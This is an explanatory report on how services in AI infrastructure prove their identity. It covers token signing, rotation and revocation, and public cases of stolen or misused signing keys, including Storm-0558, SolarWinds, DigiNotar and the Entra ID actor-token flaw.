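# Long-lived service credentials in AI infrastructure: identity-provider trust, rotation, multi-person approval and compromise exercises

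## How services prove who they are

A service credential is data that one program presents to another to prove its identity or its right to act. Credentials are needed because modern software consists largely of separate services that call one another over a network, and the connection alone doesn't identify which program sent a request. Long-lived credentials stay valid for months or years, whereas others expire within minutes.

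AI companies depend heavily on such services. Training a large model takes many machines, software that assigns jobs to them, tools that build and release code, and a store for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. All these parts use credentials to call one another. Most credentials give access to one thing, such as a single file store, but a few let their holder create valid credentials for every other program in the company.

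### One request from start to finish

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

 Suppose that a training job in the computing zone has to load a set of model weights from the data storage zone.

The cluster in this example runs Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that starts programs on a pool of machines and restarts them when they fail. Kubernetes runs each program in a unit called a pod. Every pod has a service account, which belongs to the program rather than to a person. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* describes this account as the identity of the processes running in the pod.

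When the job starts, an agent on its machine requests a token for the job's service account from the API server, the cluster's central control point, and writes it to a file that the job can read. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, such a token lasts one hour by default, and the agent replaces it before it expires. The token that every pod receives automatically is intended only for the API server, so the job here has another one intended for the storage service.

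The token follows the format defined in the internet standard *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015). It has a header, a set of statements called claims, and a signature. The values below are invented.

| Part | Field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | alg | RS256 | The signature method |
| Header | kid | key-2026-11 | Which of the issuer's keys made the signature |
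| Claims | iss | training-cluster | The issuer of the token |
| Claims | sub | weights-reader | The service account that the token stands for |
| Claims | aud | weight-storage | The intended recipient, or audience |
| Claims | iat | 1796119200 | Time of issue: 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| Claims | exp | 1796122800 | Time of expiry: 11:00 UTC the same day |
| Claims | jti | 4c19e7 | An identifier that no other token shares |
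| Signature | | a long string of characters | The result of a calculation on the header and claims with the issuer's private key |

The job sends its request with the token in the Authorization header, a line at the top of a web request. Google Cloud describes the same arrangement for calls to the Kubernetes API. The storage service then works through the token:

1. It finds the issuer's public key with the identifier key-2026-11 and tests the signature against the header and claims. If anyone has altered a single character since signing, the test fails.
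2. It compares the issuer with the list of issuers that its administrators have approved.
3. It looks for its own name in the audience field. A token made out to the billing service fails here, even with a perfect signature.
4. It compares the expiry time with its own clock. Jones and colleagues' standard permits a few minutes of leeway, because clocks on different machines drift apart.
5. It looks up whether weights-reader may read the file in question.

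The first four steps establish which identity the token represents, and the fifth determines what that identity may do. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens, written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that the guidelines recommend the same four checks before a service grants access.

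The 2015 standard is less strict than this list suggests. It makes the issuer, audience and expiry fields optional, and a service must reject a token with the wrong audience only if the token has an audience field. A token without one can therefore satisfy the standard at every service that accepts the issuer's key. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), the public draft of the NIST guidelines, requires every token to name its audience and services to reject any token that does not.

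### Kinds of credential

The token in the example is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. If an attacker copies it from the job's machine at 10:05, the storage service will accept it from the attacker's machine until 11:00. Some systems also require proof of possession, where the sender must show that it holds a private key tied to the token. A copied token is then useless without that key.

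Five kinds of credential recur in what follows, and they overlap.

- A password or API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests. An API key is in effect a password that a service provider issues to a customer's software. Many have no expiry date.
- A bearer token is any credential that works for its holder without further proof. By this definition most API keys are bearer tokens too.
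- A signed JSON web token is a token in the format shown above. Most services use it as a bearer token.
- A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, for instance the name of a server. It is not secret. A program that presents a certificate must also prove that it holds the matching private key.
- A signing key is a private key whose signature makes a token or certificate valid in the eyes of other systems.

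These kinds of credentials rely on either shared secrets or private keys. With a shared secret, both sides hold or see the same string, so the service that checks it could use it to pose as the sender, and a break-in at either end exposes it. A private key is paired with a public key. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature but not to produce new ones.

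An issuer can protect a token by computing a code over it with a secret shared with the receiving service, or by signing it with a private key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against shared secrets for this purpose because they complicate rotation, scale badly and need protection in more places. They concede that shared secrets can limit the damage from a theft. Each pair of issuer and receiving service should have its own secret, so an issuer that serves 200 services needs 200 secrets, and a thief who takes one can forge tokens for only one service. With private-key signing, a single key pair can serve all 200 services, but a thief who copies the private key can forge tokens for every one of them, a danger the next section covers.

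### Issuers, and how a verifier finds their keys

Two kinds of system issue signed credentials. An identity provider authenticates a person or program by some other means, then issues a token that states who or what they are. For a program, the other means can be a workload identity, which depends on where and how the program runs and needs no stored secret. A certificate authority signs certificates. This report uses "issuer" for both where the difference does not matter.

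In the example, the Kubernetes cluster acts as its own identity provider. Its control software signs service account tokens with a private key, and its API server checks them with the matching public key. The storage service is outside the cluster and also needs the public key. Its administrators enter the cluster's issuer name and address in its settings, and the service downloads the current public keys from that address. It checks each token with the key whose identifier matches the one in the token's header. When the cluster changes its signing key, it can publish the old and new public keys together for a while, so that tokens signed before and after the change both work.

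The storage service must also confirm that the list came from the issuer. An attacker who could answer the request for the list in the issuer's place could supply a false key and then sign tokens at will. To guard against this, the issuer's server presents a certificate for its name, and the storage service checks who signed it.

A certificate chain usually runs from the server's certificate through an intermediate certificate to a root certificate. Each certificate is a statement about a public key, and each certificate below the root is signed with the private key of the one above it. The root is signed with its own private key, so a verifier accepts it only if someone has already installed it. Operating systems and browsers come with a set of public roots, and a company with an internal certificate authority installs its own root on its machines. The verifier checks the signatures upwards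 from the server's certificate until it reaches an installed root.

Replacing a root is slow because it means changing the set of roots installed on every machine. Operators therefore try to keep the root's private key offline, bring it out only to sign intermediate certificates, and leave everyday signing to the intermediates. If an intermediate's private key leaks, the authority can withdraw that certificate and sign another without replacing the root.

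The job also relies on certificates, because it must check that it has reached the real storage service before it sends its token. An impostor could keep the token and use it. Kubernetes gives each pod a bundle of certificate authority data so that programs can confirm they have reached the cluster's real API server.

### Expiry, rotation, revocation and emergency replacement

Four different events can end a credential's use, and discussions of security policy often run them together.

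The example token stops working at 11:00 without anyone having to act, because every correctly built verifier compares the token's expiry field with the clock.

Rotation means replacing a credential on a schedule, without any sign that it has been stolen. An organisation might replace its token-signing key every three months. Because it has no reason to suspect theft, it can keep both the old and new keys valid until every service has picked up the new one. A thief with a copy of the old key can use it throughout that period.

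Revocation makes a credential invalid before it expires. Operators usually revoke a signing key by removing its public key from the published list. Verifiers that have fetched the new list then reject every token the key signed, including legitimate ones.

Revoking a single token is difficult. The storage service in the example reads everything it needs from the token and does not check with the issuer that the token is still valid. This makes the system fast and easy to scale, but it leaves the service unable to detect a revoked token. Kubernetes has no specific mechanism for revoking one of its short-lived tokens. An administrator can delete the pod, and the API server will then reject the pod's token no later than about a minute after the scheduled deletion time. An outside service that checks tokens on its own will keep accepting the token until it expires. A system can avoid this problem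 by consulting a central server on every request. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that engineers typically consider this design more secure but have historically seen it as less workable for large, decentralised systems.

Emergency replacement means revoking and reissuing credentials after a known or suspected theft. It may use the same tools as rotation, but it must omit the period when both the old and new credentials work, because a thief could keep using the old one. Any program that has not yet received the new credential therefore loses access when the old one is revoked.

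### Lifetime and reach

Lifetime and reach are separate properties of a credential. Lifetime is how long systems will accept the credential after it is issued if no one intervenes. Reach is the set of identities and resources that someone who stole the credential could impersonate or use.

A credential's lifetime is independent of its permissions. A cluster administrator's token may expire within an hour but give access to every machine in the cluster until then. An API key that can only download files from one public archive may work for ten years and be of little use to a thief.

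Kubernetes has moved from long-lived to short-lived tokens. Older versions automatically gave pods tokens that never expired. Administrators can still create such tokens by hand, but the project's documentation advises against it where short-lived tokens will do. Since version 1.29, Kubernetes by default marks the old automatically created tokens as invalid after a year without use. This does not affect tokens still in use, even if only a thief is using them.

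Signing keys stay in use for a long time and have a wide reach. In the 2025 draft of the NIST guidelines, Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally recommend that tokens stay valid for no more than one hour. Biometric Update reports that the final guidelines recommend limiting active use of the keys that sign them to 90 days in high-impact government systems and preferably less than a year elsewhere. Even an organisation that follows the 90-day recommendation may use a signing key for 2,160 times as long as a one-hour token stays valid.

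### Where AI infrastructure keeps its powerful credentials

Most of the credentials in an AI company have a modest reach. The ones that matter most to an attacker tend to sit in five places:

- Cluster administration. An administrator's credential for Kubernetes can typically start programs under any service account and read the secrets stored in the cluster. The key that signs service account tokens belongs here as well.
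- Weight storage. A credential with read access lets its holder copy a model, and one with write access lets its holder replace it. Guo and Tomlinson point out that these storage systems also draw data from external systems and may share models with outside parties, so some of the credentials involved cross company boundaries.
- Build and release pipelines. These are the automated systems that turn source code into finished software, test it and install it. They need credentials to fetch code, publish packages and change running services, often all in the same process.
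- Package mirrors. Many companies keep internal copies of the public software libraries that their programs use. Anyone who can write to the mirror can slip code into every job that installs from it, and that code can then read the job's own credentials.
- Model gateways. A gateway is a program that passes requests from a company's applications to outside model providers. It holds the company's API keys for all of those providers in one place.

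Companies do not always know what they have in these places. Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a survey in which more than 16% of organisations said they do not track the creation of new AI-related identities. The answers are self-reported, and Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing such identities, commissioned the survey.

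## Why one issuing key can open everything

An issuer's signing key lets its holder make new credentials, and that makes it a single point of trust. The argument has three premises:

- A verifier accepts any token with a valid signature from an issuer it trusts, as long as the claims inside are in order.
- A valid signature shows that someone used the issuer's private key. It doesn't show who asked for the token or whether the issuer authenticated them.
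- Anyone with a copy of the private key can sign tokens on their own computer, so the issuer's systems keep no record of a forgery.

Someone who steals the key can therefore impersonate any identity the key can sign tokens for, and the issuer can't find the forgeries by searching its own list of issued tokens. The premise about signatures holds mathematically, but the other two depend on how engineers build the system.

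### What a signature proves

The example token in the previous section uses the signature method RS256, which relies on a technique called RSA. A toy version with small numbers shows how it works. The issuer publishes two numbers, n = 3233 and e = 17, and keeps a third, d = 2753, secret. To sign a token, it first runs the header and claims through a hash function, which reduces them to a single number, h. Suppose that h = 2790. The issuer raises h to the power d, divides by n and keeps the remainder, s, as the signature:

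s = hᵈ mod n = 2790²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 65

The storage service computes h from the token for itself and applies the public numbers to the signature:

sᵉ mod n = 65¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2790

The result matches h, so the signature is valid. Real keys use an n with more than 600 digits, which makes it impractical to work out d from n and e.

The signing formula uses only h, d and n. The issuer's server checks a pod's identity before computing the signature, 65, but a thief who has the key can compute the same number on a laptop without that check. No verifier, however carefully written, can tell the two signatures apart.

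Designers can choose whether a verifier relies on the signature alone. Stateless systems, like the one in the example, rely only on the signature. Stateful systems check with a central server, which has no session to match a forged token. But Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that stateful designs don't usually work between organisations, so a company that accepts another company's tokens has to trust signatures.

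Proof of possession makes a copied token useless, but it protects much less against a stolen signing key. Each token specifies a public key, and the sender must hold the matching private key. Someone with the stolen signing key can forge a token that specifies their own public key. The check stops them only if the verifier already has a record of which key belongs to which program.

A forged token leaves no trace at the issuer, but the forger still has to present it to a service, which can log the request. An operator who compares that log with the issuer's list of issued tokens will find any token that the service accepted but the issuer did not issue. The unique identifier in the example token, 4c19e7, exists partly to allow this comparison.

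### A stolen token and a stolen signing key

The table compares two thefts from the previous section's training cluster. In one, the thief copies the weights-reader token at 10:05. In the other, the thief copies the cluster's token-signing key.

| | Stolen token | Stolen signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Identities open to the thief | weights-reader | Every service account in the cluster, including administrators' |
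| Services open to the thief | Weight storage | Every service that trusts the cluster's issuer |
| Time limit | 11:00 the same day | None until verifiers stop accepting the key |
| Record at the issuer | An entry for the original token | None |
| How to end the access | Wait for the token to expire | Withdraw the public key, which also breaks every legitimate token signed with it |

A one-hour lifetime greatly limits the damage from a stolen token but offers almost no protection if the signing key is stolen. A thief with the key can choose each token's expiry time and make another whenever one runs out.

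### The 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the most detailed public account of a stolen signing key. The Board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts, reviewed major cyber incidents for the US government.

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. It signed its own tokens with a Microsoft key, so it didn't need its victims' passwords. It entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and kept access to some of them for at least six weeks. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Its victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China,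 Nicholas Burns.

Microsoft had created that key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. It delayed the retirement because of difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems. Microsoft had designed these systems more than 20 years earlier, and staff still replaced the keys by hand and infrequently. The separate system for business customers already rotated its keys automatically, and Microsoft intended the consumer system to do the same. In 2021 Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether because of a major cloud outage that it linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were. The 2016 key therefore still worked in June 2023, more than two years after its planned retirement.

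A consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. At customers' request, Microsoft had provided a single address where their software could download the public keys of both identity systems. But it did not adequately update the software libraries that it and its partners used to check tokens, so those libraries did not distinguish consumer keys from business keys. When Exchange Online received a business-account token signed with the consumer key, it found the key on the combined list, confirmed the signature and let the sender in.

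According to the Board, Storm-0558 could use the key and this flaw to gain full access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. It could also have used the key against other applications that relied on Microsoft's identity provider. Microsoft concluded from its logs that the group accessed only Exchange Online, and believes that it chose few targets to avoid detection. The count of 22 organisations is therefore low mainly because the group limited its targets.

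#### How the State Department noticed

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, found the intrusion. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to flag unusual entries. They saw the first anomalies on 15 June. The alerts could have reflected normal activity, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but they contacted Microsoft the next day. Few if any other victims had bought the detailed logs.

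This evidence came from the service that accepted the tokens, because the issuer had none. CISA later reproduced the group's method of copying mail and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in that log.

The forged tokens led Microsoft to assume at first that the group had stolen credentials or broken into devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices on the same theory. Microsoft realised only on 26 June that its own identity system had not issued the tokens. Between 24 June and 3 July it revoked the key, cleared stored data that depended on it, corrected the flawed checks and replaced other signing keys. After the revocation, no legitimate system was signing with the 2016 key, so Microsoft could treat every signature made with it as the group's work.

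#### The unexplained theft

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 obtained the key, including an insider who copied it when Microsoft created it and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation, that the key had ended up in a crash dump (a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails) and the group had reached the dump through an engineer's account. The group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the compromised device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought.

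Microsoft never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that the published account was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly in March 2024. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and that the group might have taken other keys too. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe the key as "inadvertently exposed", which goes further than the Board's evidence supports. In April 2025 Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's security chief, still referred to the routes the company suspected the group had used, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025).

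The Board judged the intrusion preventable. If Microsoft had continued rotating keys manually, finished automating rotation or set up alerts for ageing keys, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023. But nobody knows how the group stole that key, so nobody can rule out that it could have stolen a newer one the same way.

#### What other cloud providers did

The Board asked other large cloud providers how they protected their identity systems. Many had redesigned them after Operation Aurora, a Chinese hacking campaign that hit Google and many other companies in 2009.

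Google now relies as much as possible on stateful tokens. When it issues a credential, it records a unique identifier for it in a database, so a token signed by someone else has no matching entry. Google has shortened the validity of the stateless tokens it still uses, and it rotates keys automatically where it can.

Amazon Web Services gives each customer's users and roles their own keys. The customer's software derives a narrow signing key from them and signs each request, and each signature authorises only one action. Oracle requires each customer to sign each request with its own key pair. With either method, a thief who steals one customer's key cannot use it against the others. But Amazon's method uses shared secrets, so the company has to guard its central store of them as carefully as it would guard a signing key.

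Some providers also insert secret data into genuine tokens, so that a token without it raises an alarm. The Board considers this a useful extra warning but notes that an attacker could learn to copy the data. The Board based its descriptions of all these systems on meetings with the companies that run them.

#### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft started a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. TechTarget reported that by September 2024 Microsoft's consumer and business identity systems were generating, storing and automatically rotating their signing keys in a hardware security service. Standard libraries for checking tokens covered more than 73% of the tokens that Entra ID, the business identity provider, issued for Microsoft's own applications. Wider use of these libraries matters because inconsistent checks had allowed the consumer key to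 open business mail.

In April 2025, Microsoft said it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory is shielded from the computer that hosts them. By November 2025, it had given the same kind of protection to about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens.

Microsoft's latest progress report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearing completion and twelve as having made significant progress. *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's summary of the report, puts "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7% and counts 1.4 million unused applications removed, but gives no figure for signing keys. Microsoft reported all these numbers itself.

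### Forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign

In 2020 attackers used the same weakness inside their victims' own networks. They had gained entry to thousands of organisations, including US federal agencies, by distributing malware through the software supplier SolarWinds. Some of these organisations ran their own identity provider, Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services, which signs statements about users in a format called SAML. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount that the attackers took over administrator accounts, obtained the signing certificates and forged SAML statements to read valuable email.

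The forgeries also bypassed multi-factor authentication, in which a user confirms a login with a second proof such as a code from a phone. The identity provider checks the second proof before it signs a statement, and the email service accepts that statement as evidence that the check took place, so a forger doesn't need the second proof.

A signing key is useful even to an intruder who already has an administrator's account. Defenders who discover the intrusion will probably reset passwords and close accounts, and neither step affects a copied key. Each victim's key gave access to only that victim's services, so the attackers had to repeat the theft at every organisation, whereas Storm-0558 needed only one key for all of Microsoft's customers. Attackers stole signing keys again in July 2026, as the next section describes.

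### DigiNotar and the problem of many authorities

The same reasoning applies to certificates, and the danger is greater because browsers and operating systems trust many certificate authorities at once, any of which can issue a trusted certificate for almost any website.

In June 2011, an intruder entered the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. According to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*, the intruder produced the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder compromised all the company's certificate servers, including one that made certificates for Dutch government services, and investigators found 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them, for google.com, to impersonate Google to users in Iran. Traffic from 298,140 internet addresses went to the fake sites.

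Google was not DigiNotar's customer in this matter and could have done nothing at DigiNotar to prevent the breach. Its users' security depended on the weakest certificate authority their browsers trusted.

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates, revoked some of them and told no one. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the breach came to light after a person in Iran posted on a forum about a certificate warning they saw while logging in to Gmail. The Dutch government learned of the breach on 29 August. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, someone used false certificates to eavesdrop for almost two months.

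The count of 531 is a minimum. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach, warned that the servers might have issued other certificates that nobody knew about, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*. DigiNotar lacked a complete record even though the intruder had worked on its own machines. Because no one could list all the false certificates, software makers had to reject every DigiNotar certificate, including the genuine ones, according to De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)*. The company went bankrupt that September.

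A short calculation shows how the risk adds up. Suppose that a browser trusts n authorities and that each has a probability p of losing control of its key in a given year. If the events are independent, the probability of at least one loss is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 authorities has a p = 0.1% chance of losing its key in a given year, the chance that at least one does is P = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Over ten years it rises to about 63%. A company that chooses a supplier this reliable could still face a forged certificate within the decade, because a key lost by any of the other authorities could be used to forge one.

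The 0.1% is only an illustration, and compromises of different authorities are probably not independent. Fox-IT found signs that the same person had also broken into another authority, Comodo, in March 2011. If authorities share weaknesses, the chance of at least one compromise in a given year is somewhat below 9.5%, but the chance of several in the same year is higher.

An AI company can avoid this exposure for traffic between its own services by using an internal certificate authority. It can configure each service to accept only that authority's root and ignore the public roots that came with the operating system.

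### Whether scattered secrets would be safer

These cases might suggest doing without a central issuer. Each service would keep its own password or API key for every service it calls, so no single theft would give access to all the services.

Suppose a company has 200 services, each protected by a separate long-lived secret, and thieves steal any given secret with probability q in a year. On average, they open 200q services that year. If one issuer protects all 200 services and thieves steal its key with probability p, they open 200p on average. Using one issuer therefore lowers the average number of services opened whenever p is smaller than q.

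An issuing key is usually less likely to be stolen than any one service's secret, because a company can protect one key far more thoroughly than 200 secrets in configuration files. If each secret has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and the issuing key has a 0.1% chance, the company loses an average of two services a year with scattered secrets and 0.2 with an issuing key. With scattered secrets, it also has an 87% chance of at least one theft each year.

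Averages don't show how the losses are spread over time, though. With the issuer, the company loses everything in one year out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. A company that could recover from two thefts a year might not recover from the simultaneous theft of its model weights, source code and customer data. Scattered secrets could also lead to such a loss, since a single model gateway or build pipeline may hold dozens of them.

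A central issuer has advantages that the model leaves out. Galluzzo and Regenscheid point out that it lets an organisation set access rules in one place and apply them consistently. They consider signed tokens or something similar almost unavoidable in modern systems because there are so many applications. The practical course is to keep the issuer and limit what its key can open.

### Separate issuers and stricter checks

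A company can give each environment its own issuer. The research cluster, where many people run experimental code, would then sign tokens with a different key from the training cluster's, and the weight store would accept only the training cluster's tokens. Someone who stole the research key could not use it to read the weights.

Adding issuers creates more keys to steal, so the benefit of adding them depends on where each key works. The table assumes ten environments and a 1% annual chance of theft for each key, independent of the others.

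| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft | Chance of losing all ten environments | Average number lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer for all ten | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Ten issuers, all accepted everywhere | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.96 |
| Ten issuers, each accepted only in its own environment | 9.6% | Close to zero | 0.1 |

The middle row shows the DigiNotar problem on a small scale. In the last row, the average loss is the same as with a single issuer, but losing everything at once is very unlikely. The real chance would be higher than the independence assumption implies, because the same administrators or software may manage all ten keys.

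Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend limiting each signing key to the smallest reasonable group, such as a single customer. Their 2025 draft also set shorter maximum periods of use for keys with broader scope: 30 days for a cloud provider's key serving many customers, three months for one serving a single customer, and a year for a key used only on an organisation's own premises.

Separating keys works only if verifiers enforce the separation. Microsoft had separate consumer and business keys in 2023, but the flawed libraries did not distinguish between them. A verifier must therefore link each public key to one issuer, and that issuer to the accounts it may issue credentials for.

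The audience check doesn't stop someone who has the signing key, because they can write any audience into a forged token. It can still expose a careless forger, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise services to raise an alert whenever a token's audience is missing or incorrect.

Certificates have an equivalent of separate issuers, called name constraints. When a root authority signs an intermediate certificate, it can list the names for which the intermediate may issue certificates. If the list contains only training.example.com and the names beneath it, a verifier that enforces the constraint will reject a certificate for payroll.example.com, even if its signature is valid. A company can give each cluster a constrained intermediate and keep the unconstrained root offline.

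### The Entra ID actor-token flaw

A faulty check can give an attacker access to everything even when the signing key is safe. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to act as any user of almost any organisation that used Entra ID. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes how it worked.

Entra ID keeps each customer organisation in a separate area called a tenant. When some of Microsoft's services called one another, they used credentials called actor tokens to act for users. Entra ID signed the actor token, which stayed valid for 24 hours. The calling service then placed it inside a second, unsigned token that named the user and the tenant.

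The Azure AD Graph API, an old Microsoft interface for managing tenants, checked the signature on the inner token but not whether both tokens named the same tenant. Mollema obtained a genuine actor token in a test tenant, wrote the identifier of another test tenant into the outer token, and received that tenant's data. To attack a real organisation, someone would also have needed its tenant identifier, which was public, and the internal number of one of its users, which was easy to guess because Microsoft assigned the numbers in increasing order. Mollema estimated that guessing would take minutes to hours. The attacker could then have looked up an administrator and taken over the organisation.

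Microsoft's systems did not log when they issued actor tokens, and the old interface did not log when someone read data through it. Nobody could revoke an actor token during the 24 hours it was valid. Changes to a tenant were usually logged, but the entries made them look like the work of a legitimate administrator.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide on 17 July. Microsoft's internal data showed no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Practical 365's *Death by Token* criticises Microsoft for missing it throughout the Secure Future Initiative.

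Moving signing keys into hardware could not have helped, because the attacker would have used a token that Microsoft had signed. Separate keys for separate clouds might have helped. Microsoft's national clouds, which serve particular governments, sign with their own keys, and Mollema thinks a token from the public cloud would probably not have worked there, but had no access to test this.

### Keys held in hardware

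A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates a private key and uses it without releasing it. The identity provider sends the module the data to sign, and the module returns the signature, so an intruder who copies the server's memory or disks doesn't get the key.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid require such modules for high-impact government systems. For moderate-impact systems, they also accept security chips built into ordinary servers and confidential computing, which isolates the key in protected memory. Confidential computing can be cheaper and faster, but it exposes more to attack. Speed matters because a large provider signs enormous numbers of tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that traditional modules may not be practical at every scale. Microsoft now builds a module into individual servers. According to Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency*,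 the module's keys never appear in the server's main memory, even while in use.

Storing the key in hardware does not stop misuse of the signing service. The module cannot distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones, so an intruder who controls a program authorized to use the module can have it sign any claims. The DigiNotar intruder similarly made the company's own servers produce certificates.

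The intruder is still worse off than with a copy of the key, because they have to keep their access to the signing service, and operators can record and limit every request. Microsoft had no logs that could show how its key was lost. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that providers log all access to private keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

Removing the intruder doesn't invalidate the tokens they have already obtained. They could have requested a token that lasts for years. A rule that rejects long-lived tokens might not catch them, because they could also have requested a thousand one-hour tokens with start times spread over the coming weeks. Operators can prevent this by having the signing service set the times itself. Otherwise, they have to replace the key to invalidate the tokens. Splitting a key among several holders, which a later section covers,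 makes it harder for one compromised person or machine to obtain a signature.

### Public certificate logs

Certificate Transparency attacks the premise that a forgery leaves no record. Google engineers developed it after the 2011 breaches, and it works as follows:

1. Before an authority issues a certificate for a public website, it sends the details to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the entry, usually within 24 hours.
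3. The authority includes the promises in the certificate, and major browsers reject certificates that lack them.
4. Website owners watch the logs for certificates that they did not request.

The operators of a log could try to hide or delete an entry. To prevent this, the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single hash at the top. Any change to an entry changes the top hash. An operator can prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries by supplying only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

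A thief with an authority's key can still sign a certificate, but browsers won't accept it unless the thief also submits it to public logs. If browsers had enforced this rule in 2011, Google could have found the false certificate for its site within about a day, without relying on a user in Iran to report a warning. The logs don't block a false certificate during that day, and they help only those who monitor them.

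Internal certificate authorities usually fall outside this system. Browsers don't require log entries for certificates issued under roots that a company has installed on its own machines, and few companies want to publish the names of their internal servers. A company can instead run a private log on machines that the certificate authority's administrators don't control. For tokens, the nearest equivalent is a database of issued tokens like Google's, which a service can check before it grants access.

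## How credentials leak and spread attacks in AI infrastructure

Nobody knows how Storm-0558 obtained Microsoft's signing key, but most credential leaks happen when a developer pastes a key into a program to get it working, saves the program in a shared code repository and forgets about the key. Anyone who can read the code can then use the key.

Most figures on credential leaks come from companies that sell tools for finding them. These companies benefit from alarming numbers, so their methods deserve as much attention as the totals they report.

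### How many credentials leak

GitGuardian, one of these companies, scans the code that developers publish on GitHub, the world's largest code host. Developers save their work there in batches of changes called commits. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

GitGuardian's software recognises many API keys by their format and uses machine learning to pick out passwords and other strings that have no fixed format. A filter then removes strings that only look like secrets. The company improved this filter for the 2026 edition and reran it on data back to 2021, so the yearly totals are comparable. The totals include many secrets that nobody has confirmed as working, because there is no automatic way to test a password without knowing which system it belongs to.

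Public commits grew 42.7% to 1.94 billion, faster than the number of secrets, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The record total is due more to the growth in new code than to growing carelessness. GitGuardian attributes part of the lower rate to Push Protection, a GitHub feature that blocks commits containing common kinds of key.

Leaks of keys for AI services grew much faster than leaks overall. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked AI-service keys in 2025, up 81%, including 113,000 for the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Keys from new providers are more likely to leak because secret-detection filters don't yet recognise them. Most of these keys presumably belong to the services' customers, so the count is poor evidence of how well AI companies guard their own credentials.

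AI coding tools also leaked secrets more often than human developers in 2025, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the year. Commits co-written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. From April they were also about twice as long on average, which left more room for a mistake in each one. Their leak rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human developers.

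Connecting AI models to other software creates new places where keys can be exposed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for these connections, and its configuration files often hold the credentials for the tools a model may use. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Some popular setup guides show users how to put keys directly in these files.

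### How long leaked credentials keep working

Many leaked keys remain usable for years because their owners don't revoke them. GitGuardian retested a set of secrets that it had found and confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

These two results allow a rough estimate of how fast leaked secrets die. The share still working fell from about 70% to about 64% in a year, so roughly 9% of the remaining secrets stopped working. At that rate, it would take between seven and eight years for half of the survivors to go:

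t = ln 0.5 / ln (64/70) ≈ 7.7 years

The calculation assumes a constant rate, and small changes in the two rounded percentages would change the result by a year or more. GitGuardian doesn't give the sample size. The sample also excludes secrets that their owners revoked before GitGuardian could test them, so the survival rate for all leaked secrets is probably lower than 64%.

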